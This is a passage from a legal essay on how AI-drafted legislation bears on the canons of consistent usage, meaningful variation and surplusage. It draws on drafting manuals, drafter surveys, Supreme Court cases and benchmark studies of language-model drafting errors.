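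This attitude affects the canons differently depending on the kind of word. Wade Ballou, the former head of the House counsel's office, gave Politico the example, repeated by TaxProf Blog, of deciding whether a sum of money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant". A deduction lowers taxable income, while a credit lowers the tax itself, so an expert who writes "credit" in one section and "deduction" in the next almost certainly means two things. The same expert may switch between "amount" and "sum" without noticing. The canon of meaningful variation therefore works well for an expert's terms of art but badly for ordinary words. Ballou expected AI to "miss those nuances", which would make the canon less reliable for terms of art.

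The finding is also hard to reconcile with the textualists' reasonable reader. The legal scholar George Yin, quoted on TaxProf Blog, says a mid-twentieth-century tax bill could be "just a series of snippets", small amendments that only a specialist could read in context. Members of Congress relied on committee reports to understand the text, and experts wrote both.

### What the drafters' own accounts cannot show

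These studies' evidence on word choice comes mostly from drafters' descriptions of their own work, although Shobe also counted terms in enacted laws. More than 93% of respondents shared the goal of consistent wording, but a judge needs to know how often a term changes meaning in enacted text, or how often two terms share one meaning. To measure that, researchers would have to compare statutes with what the drafters meant at the time, and the counsel's offices keep their communications with members confidential.

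Interviews are especially weak at detecting accidental changes in wording. A drafter can report adding a word to please a lobbyist, but not an unnoticed slip from "vehicle" to "motor vehicle." The studies are therefore more likely to have captured deliberate redundancy than accidental variation, which is what a court would most need to compare with a model's output.

Gluck and Bressman's survey also leaves out some of the people who write legislation. They confined their sample almost entirely to committee counsel and legislative counsel because those people were most likely to know the Supreme Court's methods. They did not survey lobbyists or the general staff of members' offices, where many first drafts now begin with a chatbot. About 650 people held the relevant counsel posts, and the 137 respondents were volunteers. They resembled a random selection of committee counsel in party and chamber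 but were older and had attended higher-ranked law schools, although the data on age and education were incomplete. Gluck and Bressman therefore report mostly raw percentages. The 18 interviews by Nourse and Schacter and the seven by Shobe are too few to support percentages.

There is also a legal objection. Manning (2015) concludes that the survey, though illuminating, gives no reason to be less sceptical about legislative intent. The survey remains the best available description of drafting practice, but it predates AI-assisted drafting by more than a decade.

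### What drafting manuals require

Drafting manuals provide a different kind of evidence, because legislative lawyers wrote them to guide drafting, not to explain themselves to researchers. The House counsel's office produced its manual in 1989 and revised it lightly in 1995. The foreword to the *House Legislative Counsel's Manual on Drafting Style* (1995) expresses the hope that it will help members, committees and staff, so it was not intended only for the office's own lawyers. The Senate office's manual dates from 1997.

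*Interpreting by the Book* (Ard 2010) compared both manuals with the canons. The House manual's rule on repeating terms, headed "Use same word over and over", tells a drafter who has found the right word not to "be afraid to use it again and again" and to avoid "an ostentatious parade of synonyms". The next rule warns against using one word in two senses in the same draft without clearly alerting the reader. Together these rules match the canons of consistent usage and meaningful variation.

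The Senate manual warns that a court "presumes that different words have different meanings". It cautions against needless words by reminding drafters of the presumption "that every word is there for a reason". Its example of a phrase to cut is "but is not limited to" in a list, which it treats as redundant.

The House manual cites the "doctrine that variations within a law are designed to ..." as one reason for a uniform style. Courts justify the doctrine by how Congress writes, and the House office advises its drafters to write that way because of the doctrine. This is circular but not unsound, because a convention can sustain itself when both sides know and follow it. The presumption is therefore only as reliable as drafters' knowledge of the convention.

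The states have similar rules. *State Legislative Drafting Manuals and Statutory Interpretation* (Hart, 2016) examines 40 public manuals from 37 states, ranging from 48 pages in Tennessee to 598 in Colorado. Their shared aim is clear and uniform legislation. The Nebraska manual is meant partly to promote uniformity "with respect to word usage", and the Texas manual settles points on which "more than one style is considered correct". Maine's drafters follow a standard style partly so that later revisions match earlier documents.

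Some state manuals also have rules for borrowed text. In Maryland, a drafter who uses another state's statute should consider "adapting and improving, rather than simply copying" it. In Montana, the drafter must be very careful to make borrowed language conform to the state's own law and style. These rules address a weakness that spliced AI drafts share.

The surveys suggest that drafters do not always follow their manuals. The House manual advises drafters to use the dictionary to find the best word. More than half of Gluck and Bressman's respondents said that drafters rarely or never use one, and one joked about the late Justice Antonin Scalia's fondness for dictionaries, saying, "Scalia is a bright guy, but no one uses a freaking dictionary". The Senate's drafters must assume that a court will find a reason for every word, but staff in both chambers add words for political effect. Not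 all the respondents worked in the offices that issue the manuals, but 28 did.

Shobe found that even in those offices, senior drafters seldom consult the manuals, which serve mainly as introductory reading for recruits. New lawyers learn to draft from senior colleagues, who supervise their work for up to two years. An outsider can therefore learn only part of how the office writes from the manual alone. In June, the House Office of the Legislative Counsel (2026) published its current guide for clients, which lists three conventions as important: the difference between "means" and "includes", the difference between "shall" and "may", and a preference for the singular.

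### *Koons Buick* and other cases

Courts have made only modest use of the manuals. As of 2014, according to Hart, three Supreme Court cases and six federal appellate cases had cited the congressional ones. The earliest of the Supreme Court cases, *Koons Buick Pontiac GMC v. Nigh* (2004), concerned the Truth in Lending Act, a federal law on consumer credit. One of its subparagraphs contained three clauses on damages:

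- Clause (i) let a borrower recover twice the finance charge on a consumer loan.
- Clause (ii) dealt with leases and set a limit of $1,000 on "liability under this subparagraph".
- Clause (iii), which Congress added in 1995, dealt with certain loans secured on a home or other real property, and had its own limit of $2,000.

Before 1995, courts applied the $1,000 limit to clause (i) as well, because both clauses belonged to the subparagraph. Nigh sued under clause (i) and won more than $1,000 in the lower courts. He argued that the limit could no longer cover the whole subparagraph, since clause (iii) had its own limit, and so it should not cover clause (i) either.

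Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, rejected this. She cited both manuals for the order in which Congress divides a section: subsections contain paragraphs, paragraphs contain subparagraphs, and subparagraphs contain clauses. Under that scheme, "this subparagraph" included clause (i), and she found no evidence that Congress had meant to change the settled reading in 1995. Justice Scalia, dissenting, accepted the scheme but thought the word "liability" was indeterminate, and he read the structure as confining the limit to leases.

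The manuals were useful in *Koons Buick* because drafters follow the convention for naming a statute's subdivisions almost mechanically. Shobe reports that the legislative counsel's offices use software with a template that formats bills automatically. A template can't stop a drafter from using two words for one thing, so the decision gives little reason to trust a manual on word choice.

*Carr v. United States* (2010) dealt more directly with wording. A federal law punished anyone who was required to register as a sex offender, "travels" between states and knowingly fails to register. The Court had to decide whether it covered someone who had travelled before the law took effect. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito relied on the instruction in both manuals that a law should be written as of the time someone reads it, so that the present tense could include earlier journeys. He also cited the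 manuals of nine states. The majority held that only travel after the law took effect counted. It did not reject the drafting convention in general, but thought other evidence of meaning outweighed it in this statute.

Only the US Tax Court has used the House manual to support the canon of consistent usage. In *Rochelle v. Commissioner* (2001), Judge Herbert Chabot objected in dissent that his colleagues had read "shall" as mandatory in some places in a statute and not in others. He quoted the manual's rules on repeating words and on not using one word in two ways. Two majority opinions the following year cited the manual as additional support for the canon.

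### Ard's and Hart's recommendations

Ard argues that textualists, who distrust most material outside the statute, can accept drafting manuals. A staffer or lobbyist can insert a remark in a committee report to influence a later lawsuit, but manual writers have little opportunity to do this because they do not know which disputes will arise. Ard adds that drafting conventions are part of making the law, since a legislator who asks for a bill accepts the drafters' shared way of writing it.

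Ard also argues that a court should not defer to a manual's account of what the case law requires, because interpreting cases is the court's job. The court may, however, treat the account as evidence that the drafter had a certain convention in mind. Ard concedes that a convention few readers know resembles "a secret code" more than ordinary meaning. When he looked for the Senate manual in March 2010, he found it in only three libraries. He thought wider circulation would solve this problem.

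Ard claimed that the manuals show conventions shared by legislators, their staff and legislative counsel. He wrote before Gluck and Bressman's survey, and his claim now looks too strong for the surplusage canon. It holds up better for consistent usage within an Act, where the manuals match the drafters' stated goal.

Hart considers state courts, which hear 98% of cases in the United States. Courts in several states already cite drafting manuals. Hart recommends that courts use a manual's description of the drafting office to help judge legislative history, and its conventions to help determine what particular words mean. The weight courts give a manual should, in Hart's view, depend on the state, because the institutions differ so much. In Pennsylvania the manual is part of the state's regulations. Other manuals are internal documents for professional drafters, and some also include instructions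 for outsiders.

The evidence supports caution about drafting conventions more than a general endorsement of them. A convention affects a statute only if its drafters knew the convention, and that knowledge varies from one legislature to the next.

### When the office never worked on the text

If a lobbyist's assistant produces a bill with a chatbot and nobody in the drafting office revises its wording, the drafting manual cannot be evidence of why "motor" appears in section 2, because no one who chose or approved the word was following the manual.

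How often this happens depends on the legislature's rules. Wisconsin law requires its Legislative Reference Bureau to prepare all legislation, so a court there can reasonably assume that people who use the manual have worked on every bill. Several other states require members to submit bills to the drafting office before filing them, but many of those rules cover only format, technical correctness or style, so the office may not correct inconsistent word choices. Elsewhere, outside drafters may prepare bills without the office. The American Legislative Exchange Council writes model bills for state legislators. About 1,000 bills a year are based on them, and about a fifth of those become law.

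The invented figures from the parks example show how much this can matter, even between two legislatures with the same manual and its rule against synonyms. If the office reviews every bill, all drafts count as carefully edited, and the judge again ends at an 82% chance that the difference is deliberate. If half of the bills avoid review and come out like spliced drafts, the average rate of needless changes is 22.5%, the likelihood ratio falls to 4, and the judge ends at 50%.

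Ard argues that members vote with confidence that the same conventions apply to every bill, even if they could not list them. On that view the convention belongs to the whole legislature, so the presumption can apply no matter who wrote the text, and an outside drafter who ignores the convention takes the risk. This is a defensible rule for reading statutes, but it uses the canon to assign the consequences of bad drafting and no longer as evidence that anyone chose the word to convey a difference. It also depends on people outside the drafting office knowing the convention, and Ard found that few do.

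Structural conventions are followed somewhat more reliably than that when no lawyer is involved. Even on the House's formatting-only track, the headings and numbering should follow the usual scheme. But the words "under this subparagraph" stay as the client supplied them, and someone who has never seen the manual may have meant the clause. A court could still apply the reasoning in *Koons Buick* to such a statute, but with less confidence.

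An outside drafter can also follow a manual, because both congressional manuals and most state manuals are public. Someone drafting with a chatbot can paste the rules on repeated words and synonyms into the prompt. The manual would then be relevant evidence again, if the model followed those rules throughout the bill.

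## How language models choose words

A language model's choice of words depends on its context and on the patterns it learned in training. The context is all the text supplied for the current answer, including the request, any pasted documents and whatever the model has already written. Pasting a drafting manual into a prompt can work because it adds the manual to the context. A bill stays consistent only if the context outweighs the learned patterns wherever the two disagree. Most of the faults that matter for the canons arise when something is missing from the context or when phrasing learned in training overrides it.

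### Synonyms and defined terms

Suppose a model drafting a transport bill defines "vehicle" in section 2 and must refer to the same thing in section 30. The definition and every earlier use make "vehicle" the most likely choice. But "automobile" and "motor vehicle" still have some probability, partly because the model also learned from prose in which people vary their words. If the model picks "automobile", that word becomes part of the context and makes another slip more likely.

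Even a small chance of error at each use of a defined term adds up over a long bill. If a model had a 1% chance of substituting a synonym at each use (an invented figure), a bill with 70 uses would have a 51% chance of containing at least one substitution. At 0.1% per use, that chance would fall to 7%, but a bill with 700 uses would still have a 50% chance.

Nobody appears to have counted how often AI-drafted bills switch between terms for the same thing. *LegalEval-Q* (Li and Wu, 2025) scored 49 models on clarity, coherence and terminology, and models that reason before answering did best. However, it tested answers to questions about Chinese law, and a model can use correct professional terms while still switching between them.

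The closest evidence concerns how models read defined terms. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) first tested whether models apply a definition supplied in the prompt, using 1,244 human-written items that give a familiar word a new meaning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning on 99.8% of the items, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on only 63.0%.

Wu and Xiao then withheld the definitions. They invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and asked multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on what a term meant in that workplace.

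| Type of term | Wrong answers without the definition: DeepSeek V4 Flash | Wrong answers without the definition: GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| Made-up word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Both models did worst on common words with a new meaning, probably because they used the ordinary one. Statutes contain many such words, since drafters define "employee" or "State" to cover more or less than a reader would expect. If someone asks a chatbot to draft section 30 without showing it the definitions in section 2, it is therefore likely to use the ordinary meanings, and the mistake won't be apparent from the text.

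Asking a model the same question again is little help. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of the 761 invented-vocabulary questions wrong, and on 93 of those it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. On the redefined common words, its stated confidence identified its errors no better than chance.

Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%, whereas an explanation of the term that the model wrote from its own general knowledge raised it only to 71%. A staffer should therefore get most of the benefit by pasting in the bill's definitions, and probably will not get it by telling the chatbot to be careful with definitions.

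The results were weaker on commercial contracts, where the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the answer key, which a model had drafted. When two other models checked 20 of the contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. In practice, many tools search a long document and show the model only the passages that seem relevant, which can leave out the definition it needs. In Wu and Xiao's contract tests, those passages included the definition between 29% and 44% of the time.

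### Padding and stock phrases

Lawyers often use paired words, such as "null and void" or "terms and conditions". Once a model has produced the first half of a familiar pair, the second half is a likely continuation whether or not it adds meaning. Training that rewards answers people find helpful may also encourage these pairs if longer text looks more thorough.

In an early Australian example, Hill asked ChatGPT to define domestic violence and compared the answers with a definition that the Law Council of Australia had developed with community groups. Hill, a legal academic who trained as a legislative drafter, reported the comparison in *Legislation for AI Legislation with AI*, a 2023 article in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole*.

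One of ChatGPT's definitions twice used "including but not limited to", a phrase that the US Senate's manual tells drafters to cut. When Hill asked for a statute in the style of the Northern Territory, ChatGPT defined domestic violence as a "systematic and intentional pattern of coercive and controlling behavior". In later sections, the abuser would "establish and maintain dominance" and the state was to "prevent and mitigate" abuse. Hill judged that a non-lawyer would find this close enough, but that it did not resemble Australian legislation.

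The extra words "systematic", "intentional" and "pattern" may be there for emphasis, but each sets a condition that a single assault might not meet. The Law Council's definition starts from "behaviour by a person" and does not require a pattern.

Yet the Law Council's text also contains pairs, including "emotionally or psychologically abusive" and "controls or dominates", so padding alone doesn't show that a machine wrote a text. To test whether models pad more than people, a researcher would have to give both the same instructions and count the padding in each draft. Nobody seems to have done this for legislation.

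Imitation causes a related problem when a model writes a stock phrase in place of a rule that nobody has worked out. Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, found examples in the largest recent test of AI clause drafting. They asked four small, cheap models for 22 kinds of contract clause, with prompts aimed at 34 kinds of failure. Three models, including one of the four being tested, scored each clause on nine dimensions, and the worst score became its overall rating. People reviewed about a tenth of the results.

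Of the 8,956 clauses, 23.9% were ready to use and 22.9% were problematic or possibly unenforceable. Most of the others were ambiguous or risky. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote stable, conventional text, but a clause requiring "commercially reasonable safeguards" could leave out any security standard or any duty to report a breach. A court looking for a deliberate choice behind "commercially reasonable" would find only a phrase common in contracts.

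GPT-5.4 Nano produced ready-to-use clauses 42.6% of the time, against 9.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both are lightweight models, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest ones. No scoring dimension directly measures redundant wording. One covers conflicts with definitions and neighbouring clauses, and the completeness dimension covers only missing content, so a padded clause could score very well.

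### False cross-references

A phrase such as "subject to section 14(b)" is correct only if section 14(b) exists and deals with the right subject. A model can write the phrase before anyone has written section 14, and the reference may become wrong later if someone inserts a section before section 14. When a model cites another statute that is not in its context and that it cannot look up, it has to rely on patterns learned in training for the section number. For a seldom-cited Act, these patterns may be too weak to determine the number, in which case the model produces a plausible one that may be wrong.

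Hill's printed transcripts show ChatGPT placing the Northern Territory's definition of domestic violence in section 6 of the Territory's 2007 Act in February 2023, then in section 4 two weeks later. At least one answer must be wrong, although Hill had described the February comparison as "realistic and accurate". If Hill, a former drafter writing about AI's reliability, can miss a wrong section number, a busy staffer can too.

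The best figures on statutory citation come from *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), which tested leading models on the Bluebook, the standard American guide to legal citation. The models got 60.2% of citations to printed federal statutes right, 46.6% for printed state statutes and only 6.6% for statutes in electronic databases. They got 49.2% right for committee reports and similar legislative documents. A citation can fail this test because the publisher or date is wrong even when the section number is correct, so the figures don't show how often models invent sections.

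A reference to a missing section is probably the easiest fault in AI drafting to remove, because ordinary software can check whether the section exists. A reference to a real section on the wrong subject is harder to remove, because a person or a program has to read both provisions.

### Pasted answers and partial edits

Text from separate conversations with a chatbot may not fit together. ChatGPT, for example, gave Hill a definition that covered behaviour that is "threatening, coercive, or controlling", so any one of the three would be enough, but its sample statute required behaviour that was "coercive and controlling". The earlier answer also listed psychological abuse separately from emotional abuse, and the statute left it out. If a sponsor had used one answer for the definition and the other for the penalties, a court would have had to explain both differences, though neither answer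 was obviously wrong by itself. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) calls this kind of contradiction a cross-section defect, because a reader can notice it only by looking at both sections.

Partial editing can also create an unintended distinction, as when a lawyer narrows "vehicle" to "motor vehicle" in section 1 but overlooks section 3. People made this mistake long before language models, but someone who wrote the whole bill is more likely to remember where else the word appears than someone editing a model's draft.

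Letting a model make the edits has its own risks. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing tasks in 52 professional fields, from computer code to music notation. Even the best models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 rounds. The errors were few but severe, so many rounds may have done no damage while one spoiled a whole passage.

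A bill can easily go through 20 rounds of changes, and a person checking only the latest change would miss a severe error in an unrelated section. It is safer to ask the model for the amended provision alone, insert it by hand and compare the two versions of the bill with ordinary software. Newer models may do better, but that would have to be tested on bills.

### Where a model could do better than people

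A model that has the whole bill in its context also has an advantage over the committees in Gluck and Bressman's survey, which worked as "islands" on separate parts of one statute. The model doesn't get tired, and it can apply the rule "use same word over and over" as readily on page 900 as on page 1. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on stated redefinitions suggests that this advantage may be real. But that test used short items, and a long bill contains hundreds of definitions that must all hold at once.

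Models also compare favourably with lawyers in tests of general drafting quality. LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) describes a comparison by LegalBenchmarks.ai of 13 AI tools with human lawyers on 30 real-world contract tasks. The lawyers produced a reliable first draft 56.7% of the time on average. The best lawyer reached 70%, and the best tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3%. That lead is one draft out of 30, so it is fairer to say that the best tool equalled the best lawyer and was clearly better than the average one.

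Older models had already done well on simpler work. Hemrajani (2025), in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, had 50 law students rate anonymous work by five models available in April 2024 and by a lawyer with one year's experience. The models often matched or surpassed the lawyer at drafting, and the students judged Claude 3's draft to be human-written 61% of the time, the same rate as for the lawyer's. But the models often invented material when doing legal research. This fits the cross-reference examples, where a model writes fluent text without having the facts it needs.

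People have tried models on legislation less systematically. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes how Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick tested ChatGPT and Grok on the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul US military purchasing. The models produced detailed notes and suggested improvements, which the university called promising. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that a model could help a lawmaker write a first draft, and compared the help to a spell checker's.

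None of these tests counted how often a model changed terms, and none compared a bill that a model drafted using a legislature's drafting manual with the work of professional counsel. The argument that models are more consistent relies on a plausible mechanism and on tests of related skills.

### Checking a finished draft

A model can also review a bill that people wrote. In seconds, it can list concepts that appear under two names and phrases that seem to repeat others. The list is useful only if it includes the real faults and few false alarms.

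The small models of 2024 and 2025 failed that test. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts, including inconsistent use of defined terms and broken cross-references. They mixed the altered contracts with intact versions and asked four models whether each one contained a discrepancy. For inconsistent terms in one large set of contracts, where guessing would have been right about half the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 50.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 47.7%.

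Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91% of the altered contracts, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the intact ones. GPT-4o-mini was right only 32.2% of the time, which means it flagged intact contracts more often than altered ones. A model that couldn't tell them apart should score near 50%, so something in the test may have skewed GPT-4o-mini's answers. The real contracts may also have contained flaws before anyone altered them.

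A more dependable method is to have a model translate the legal text into formal rules and a conventional program check whether the rules conflict. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tested this on the US tax code. GPT-4o alone found an inconsistency with only one of three prompting methods. When the researchers used a model to help turn the provisions into Prolog, a logic programming language, the resulting program detected the inconsistency every time it ran. A person still has to confirm that the formal rules match the statute, because the program will apply a mistranslated rule as consistently as a correct one.

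*Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) reports a similar success with ContractCheck, which found all the faults that its developers had planted in a realistic contract for the purchase of a company. One fault was a clause about real estate, although the contract stated elsewhere that the company owned none. Such programs detect conflicts between rules, and a needless synonym creates no conflict unless the program treats the two words as different things. They would therefore help most with contradictions and least with the stray "motor".

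A checker that compared parallel provisions could have caught a recent mistake in Estonia. Late in 2025, parliament passed a law lowering the gambling tax in yearly steps. According to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax*, the provision for 2026 mistakenly applied the rate only to "skill games", while those for later years included games of chance. Online casinos therefore owed no tax for 2026, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

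Accounts differ on whether AI exposed the error. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, credits an AI tool built by a member of the public with flagging it. ModParl's *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that a former government technology chief built the tool in a day, after the error had come to light. If that is right, the case shows that such tools are quick to build, but it is much weaker evidence that one would have found the error unprompted.

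Legislatures are testing AI cautiously. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed a prototype that checks bills against drafting standards. Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation* lists shorter drafting times and fewer errors from outdated material as expected benefits, but gives no results from actual use. Apolitical's *New Zealand testing whether AI can draft plain language summaries* describes how the office that drafts New Zealand's laws tried a model on explanatory notes, the plain-language summaries attached to bills, but not on the laws themselves.

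### The Congressional Research Service's trial

On June 25, 2026, Karen Donfried, director of the Congressional Research Service, told the Committee on House Administration that the service had spent two years testing six models' summaries of about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of the summaries met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. That is the most quoted official figure on AI and American bills. The news site Legis1 puts the number of summaries at 3,000, so fewer than 90 met the standards.

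This is a poor result, but it doesn't measure drafting. A summary must leave out most of the bill and describe the rest fairly, while a drafter must get every term and reference right in the full text. The published figure does not separate the four standards, so a summary could have failed for lack of relevance even if the model understood every section. The figure also doesn't show how the newest model did compared with the oldest, which matters in a trial lasting two years. The result is mainly relevant to using models to check bills, because a model that misdescribes a bill may not reliably judge whether its provisions fit together.

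Donfried explains in the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* that the service broke the work into steps and looked for those a model could do, beginning with identifying which bills are about to reach the floor. With more money, the service would also train a model on legislative data.

### Enacted text

Nobody has measured any of these faults in enacted statutes. Most of the experiments used contracts, and several used models that have since been replaced. Stronger models have almost eliminated one fault, the failure to apply a definition given in the prompt. Better prompts also help, mainly by including the definition. GPT-6 Astra's 36.5% error rate on redefined words shows that a stronger model doesn't make up for a missing definition. There are no figures on whether padding or needless synonyms have become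 rarer.

Researchers could give the same policy instructions to legislative counsel, to a model with the drafting manual and to a person pasting together separate chatbot answers, then count the word changes that nobody intended. That would replace the invented 5% and 40% in the parks example with measured rates. Counting needless synonyms in laws passed before and after 2022 would be less informative, because published statutes don't identify their AI-written parts and the counsel's offices were changing in the same years.

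## The presumption that no word is redundant

Padding is the fault in AI-written text that bears most directly on the surplusage canon. A judge turns to the canon when a text has two possible readings and one seems to make some words redundant. The judge then checks whether, under that reading, any case would come out differently without those words. If none would, the canon favours the other reading.

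Judges use the surplusage canon far more than related canons. *The Belt-and-Suspenders Canon* (Leib and Brudney, 2020) cites a count of about 4,291 judicial uses between 2000 and 2015, against 991 for *expressio unius*, the canon that naming one thing implies excluding others. Ten states have written the surplusage canon into their codes. The federal judge Richard Posner objected in 1983 that judicial opinions and academic articles contain surplusage too, and asked whether judges and academics were less careful than legislators. Justice Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner later answered that a legislature unable to remove unnecessary words should hire "eagle-eyed editors".

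Even Scalia wrote, in a 2011 dissent, that the canon "is not a canon against verbosity", so a court need not find a separate meaning for every word of a long-winded phrase.

### *Pulsifer v. United States*

The canon did decisive work in the Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Mark Pulsifer pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a minimum of 15 years in prison. A "safety valve" in federal law lets judges go below such minimums if the defendant meets five conditions, one of which concerns past crimes. The defendant must not have:

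- (A) more than 4 criminal history points, leaving out points from 1-point offences;
- (B) a prior 3-point offence; and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offence.

The points come from the federal sentencing guidelines, which assign three to a sentence of more than 13 months and two to a sentence of between 60 days and 13 months. Pulsifer had two 3-point offences, so he met A and B but not C. He argued that only meeting all three should disqualify a defendant, while the government argued that any one was enough. Seven appeals courts had split four to three in the government's favour.

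Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six justices, thought the grammar allowed both readings, and used arithmetic to choose between them. On Pulsifer's reading, a disqualified defendant must have a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence, which add up to 5 points. Subparagraph A, which requires more than 4 points, would therefore never change the result. Kagan wrote that this alone refuted Pulsifer's reading, because it made one of three provisions redundant, which was "no odd word or stray phrase". She also pointed out that his reading would spare a defendant with five violent 3-point offences and no 2-point offence, but disqualify someone with a much shorter record.

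Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, denied that subparagraph A was redundant. Under the guidelines, old convictions stop counting towards a defendant's total. Suppose a man finished a sentence for a 3-point offence 20 years ago and has a recent 2-point violent offence. On Gorsuch's view, he has both kinds of offence but only 2 points, so on Pulsifer's reading subparagraph A keeps him eligible. Kagan replied that an offence adding no points is not a 3-point offence at all. Gorsuch thought this added words to B and C to create a redundancy and then cure it.

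So the canon could not settle the case until the justices had decided what "3-point offense" meant, and they disagreed about that. Gorsuch added that the canon assumes careful drafting, while the government's reading depended on Congress having been careless elsewhere in the same provision.

### When courts accept redundancy

In the Supreme Court case *Marx v. General Revenue Corporation* (2013), Olivea Marx had sued a debt collector and lost, and the trial court had ordered her to pay $4,543.03 in costs. Federal courts can normally make the loser pay costs. But the debt collection statute says that when someone sues in bad faith and to harass, the court may award the defendant lawyers' fees "and costs". Marx argued that those two words would be pointless if courts could award costs anyway, so the statute must forbid costs against people who sue in good faith.

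Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, answered that Congress could have added the words to remove doubt. Even if they were superfluous, he gave three reasons why the canon had little force:

- The canon helps only if a rival reading gives every word an effect. Here no reading did, because courts could already award lawyers' fees against people who sue in bad faith.
- Congress often repeats the ordinary rule when it legislates about costs.
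- The canon is strongest within one statutory scheme, and the general rule on costs came from elsewhere.

If an AI model has padded a provision so heavily that every reading leaves some words redundant, a judge cannot use the canon to choose between readings, and so is not misled by it.

*Barton v. Barr* (2020) is harder to reconcile with *Pulsifer*. A lawful permanent resident facing deportation can ask to stay after seven years of continuous residence. The period ends early if the person commits a listed offence that makes them either "inadmissible" or "removable". Andre Barton had already been admitted, but the Court held, by five votes to four, that an offence could still make him inadmissible. On that view any listed offence makes a resident inadmissible, so the clause about being removable has no effect.

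Rathod explains in *Divided court upholds restrictive reading of immigration statute* that Justice Brett Kavanaugh conceded that his reading in *Barton* left a clause redundant, and replied that "redundancies are common in statutory drafting". Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent offered a reading that gave every clause an effect, which met the condition in *Marx*, but the majority still did not follow the canon. Four years later Kavanaugh joined Kagan's opinion in *Pulsifer*, which gave the canon more weight. The redundant text was a numbered subparagraph in *Pulsifer* and a clause within a sentence in *Barton*, but that difference in size seems too small to explain the difference in weight.

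The Court has since discounted the canon again. Oyez, a site that summarises Supreme Court cases, reports that in *Postal Service v. Konan*, from the 2025 term, the majority held that the canon yields to the more fundamental rule that statutes mean what they say. Four justices dissented.

*Chickasaw Nation v. United States* (2001) went furthest, because the Court treated a reference in a statute as a mistake. A law on tribal gambling made the tax provisions "concerning the reporting and withholding of taxes" apply to tribes in the same way as to states. A parenthesis listed chapter 35 of the tax code among the examples. But chapter 35 has nothing to do with reporting or withholding. It taxes gambling, and it exempts some gambling run by states. Two tribes argued that the reference must have some purpose, and that the only possible one was to give them the states' exemption.

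Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for seven justices, accepted that his reading made the reference to chapter 35 surplus. He called the chapter "simply a bad example" and compared the provision to advice to test-drive some cars, "including Plymouth, Nissan, Chevrolet, Ford, and Kitchenaid", the last of which is a kitchen appliance brand. An earlier bill had covered "taxation" as well as reporting and withholding, and Breyer thought a Senate committee had deleted that word but forgotten to delete the reference that went with it.

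Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting with one colleague, agreed that somebody had made a mistake but disputed that the Court knew what it was. The committee had added the parenthesis and narrowed the description, and nobody could tell which it did first, so the narrow description might equally have been the error.

Someone who edits a bill with a chatbot can easily leave behind a stale reference of this kind, and *Chickasaw Nation* gives a court authority to disregard it. But Breyer could support his explanation with a published earlier bill. If the earlier versions exist only in a staffer's chat history, a judge sees a reference that doesn't fit and cannot find out why.

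### Doubled words

A model's padding is most likely to appear in lawyers' pairs such as "null and void", and courts have often set the canon aside for these phrases. Leib and Brudney collect the cases. In *Freeman v. Quicken Loans* (2012), a unanimous Supreme Court refused to find three separate meanings in "portion, split, or percentage". In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), a federal appeals court considered a law that lets a "victim" of certain sex crimes who "suffers personal injury" sue for damages. The court did not require the victim to prove an injury separately, and asked how someone ordered to "cease and desist" could cease but not desist.

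In *State v. Nelson* (2014), judges disagreed about whether a phrase was such a pair. Minnesota made it a crime to fail to provide "care and support" for a child. Nelson admitted that he had not paid support, but said the state had not proved that he failed to care for his children. The state supreme court agreed with him, partly because it had to give each word an effect. The dissent thought "care and support" was a doublet that had meant financial support for over 90 years. The legislature soon changed the law to override the decision. Scalia and Garner had written that strings of synonyms are so easy to detect that judges can discount the canon, but *Nelson* suggests that they are not always easy to detect.

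Leib and Brudney suggest that one reason doublets persist is that a drafter who uses only half of a familiar pair risks a court inferring that the missing half matters. A judge can't tell from the finished statute whether a drafter kept a pair for this reason or a model reproduced it as a stock phrase.

### The Arizona definition

Arizona's deepfake law lets the canon be tested on wording from ChatGPT. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Used to Write Part of Arizona State Law on Deepfakes* (2024) reports that the sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, wanted help with the technical part, so the definition's paragraph on technology is the most likely to be ChatGPT's. He said several human lawyers reviewed the language, according to KJZZ's *An Arizona law regulating AI was crafted with the use of AI* (2024).

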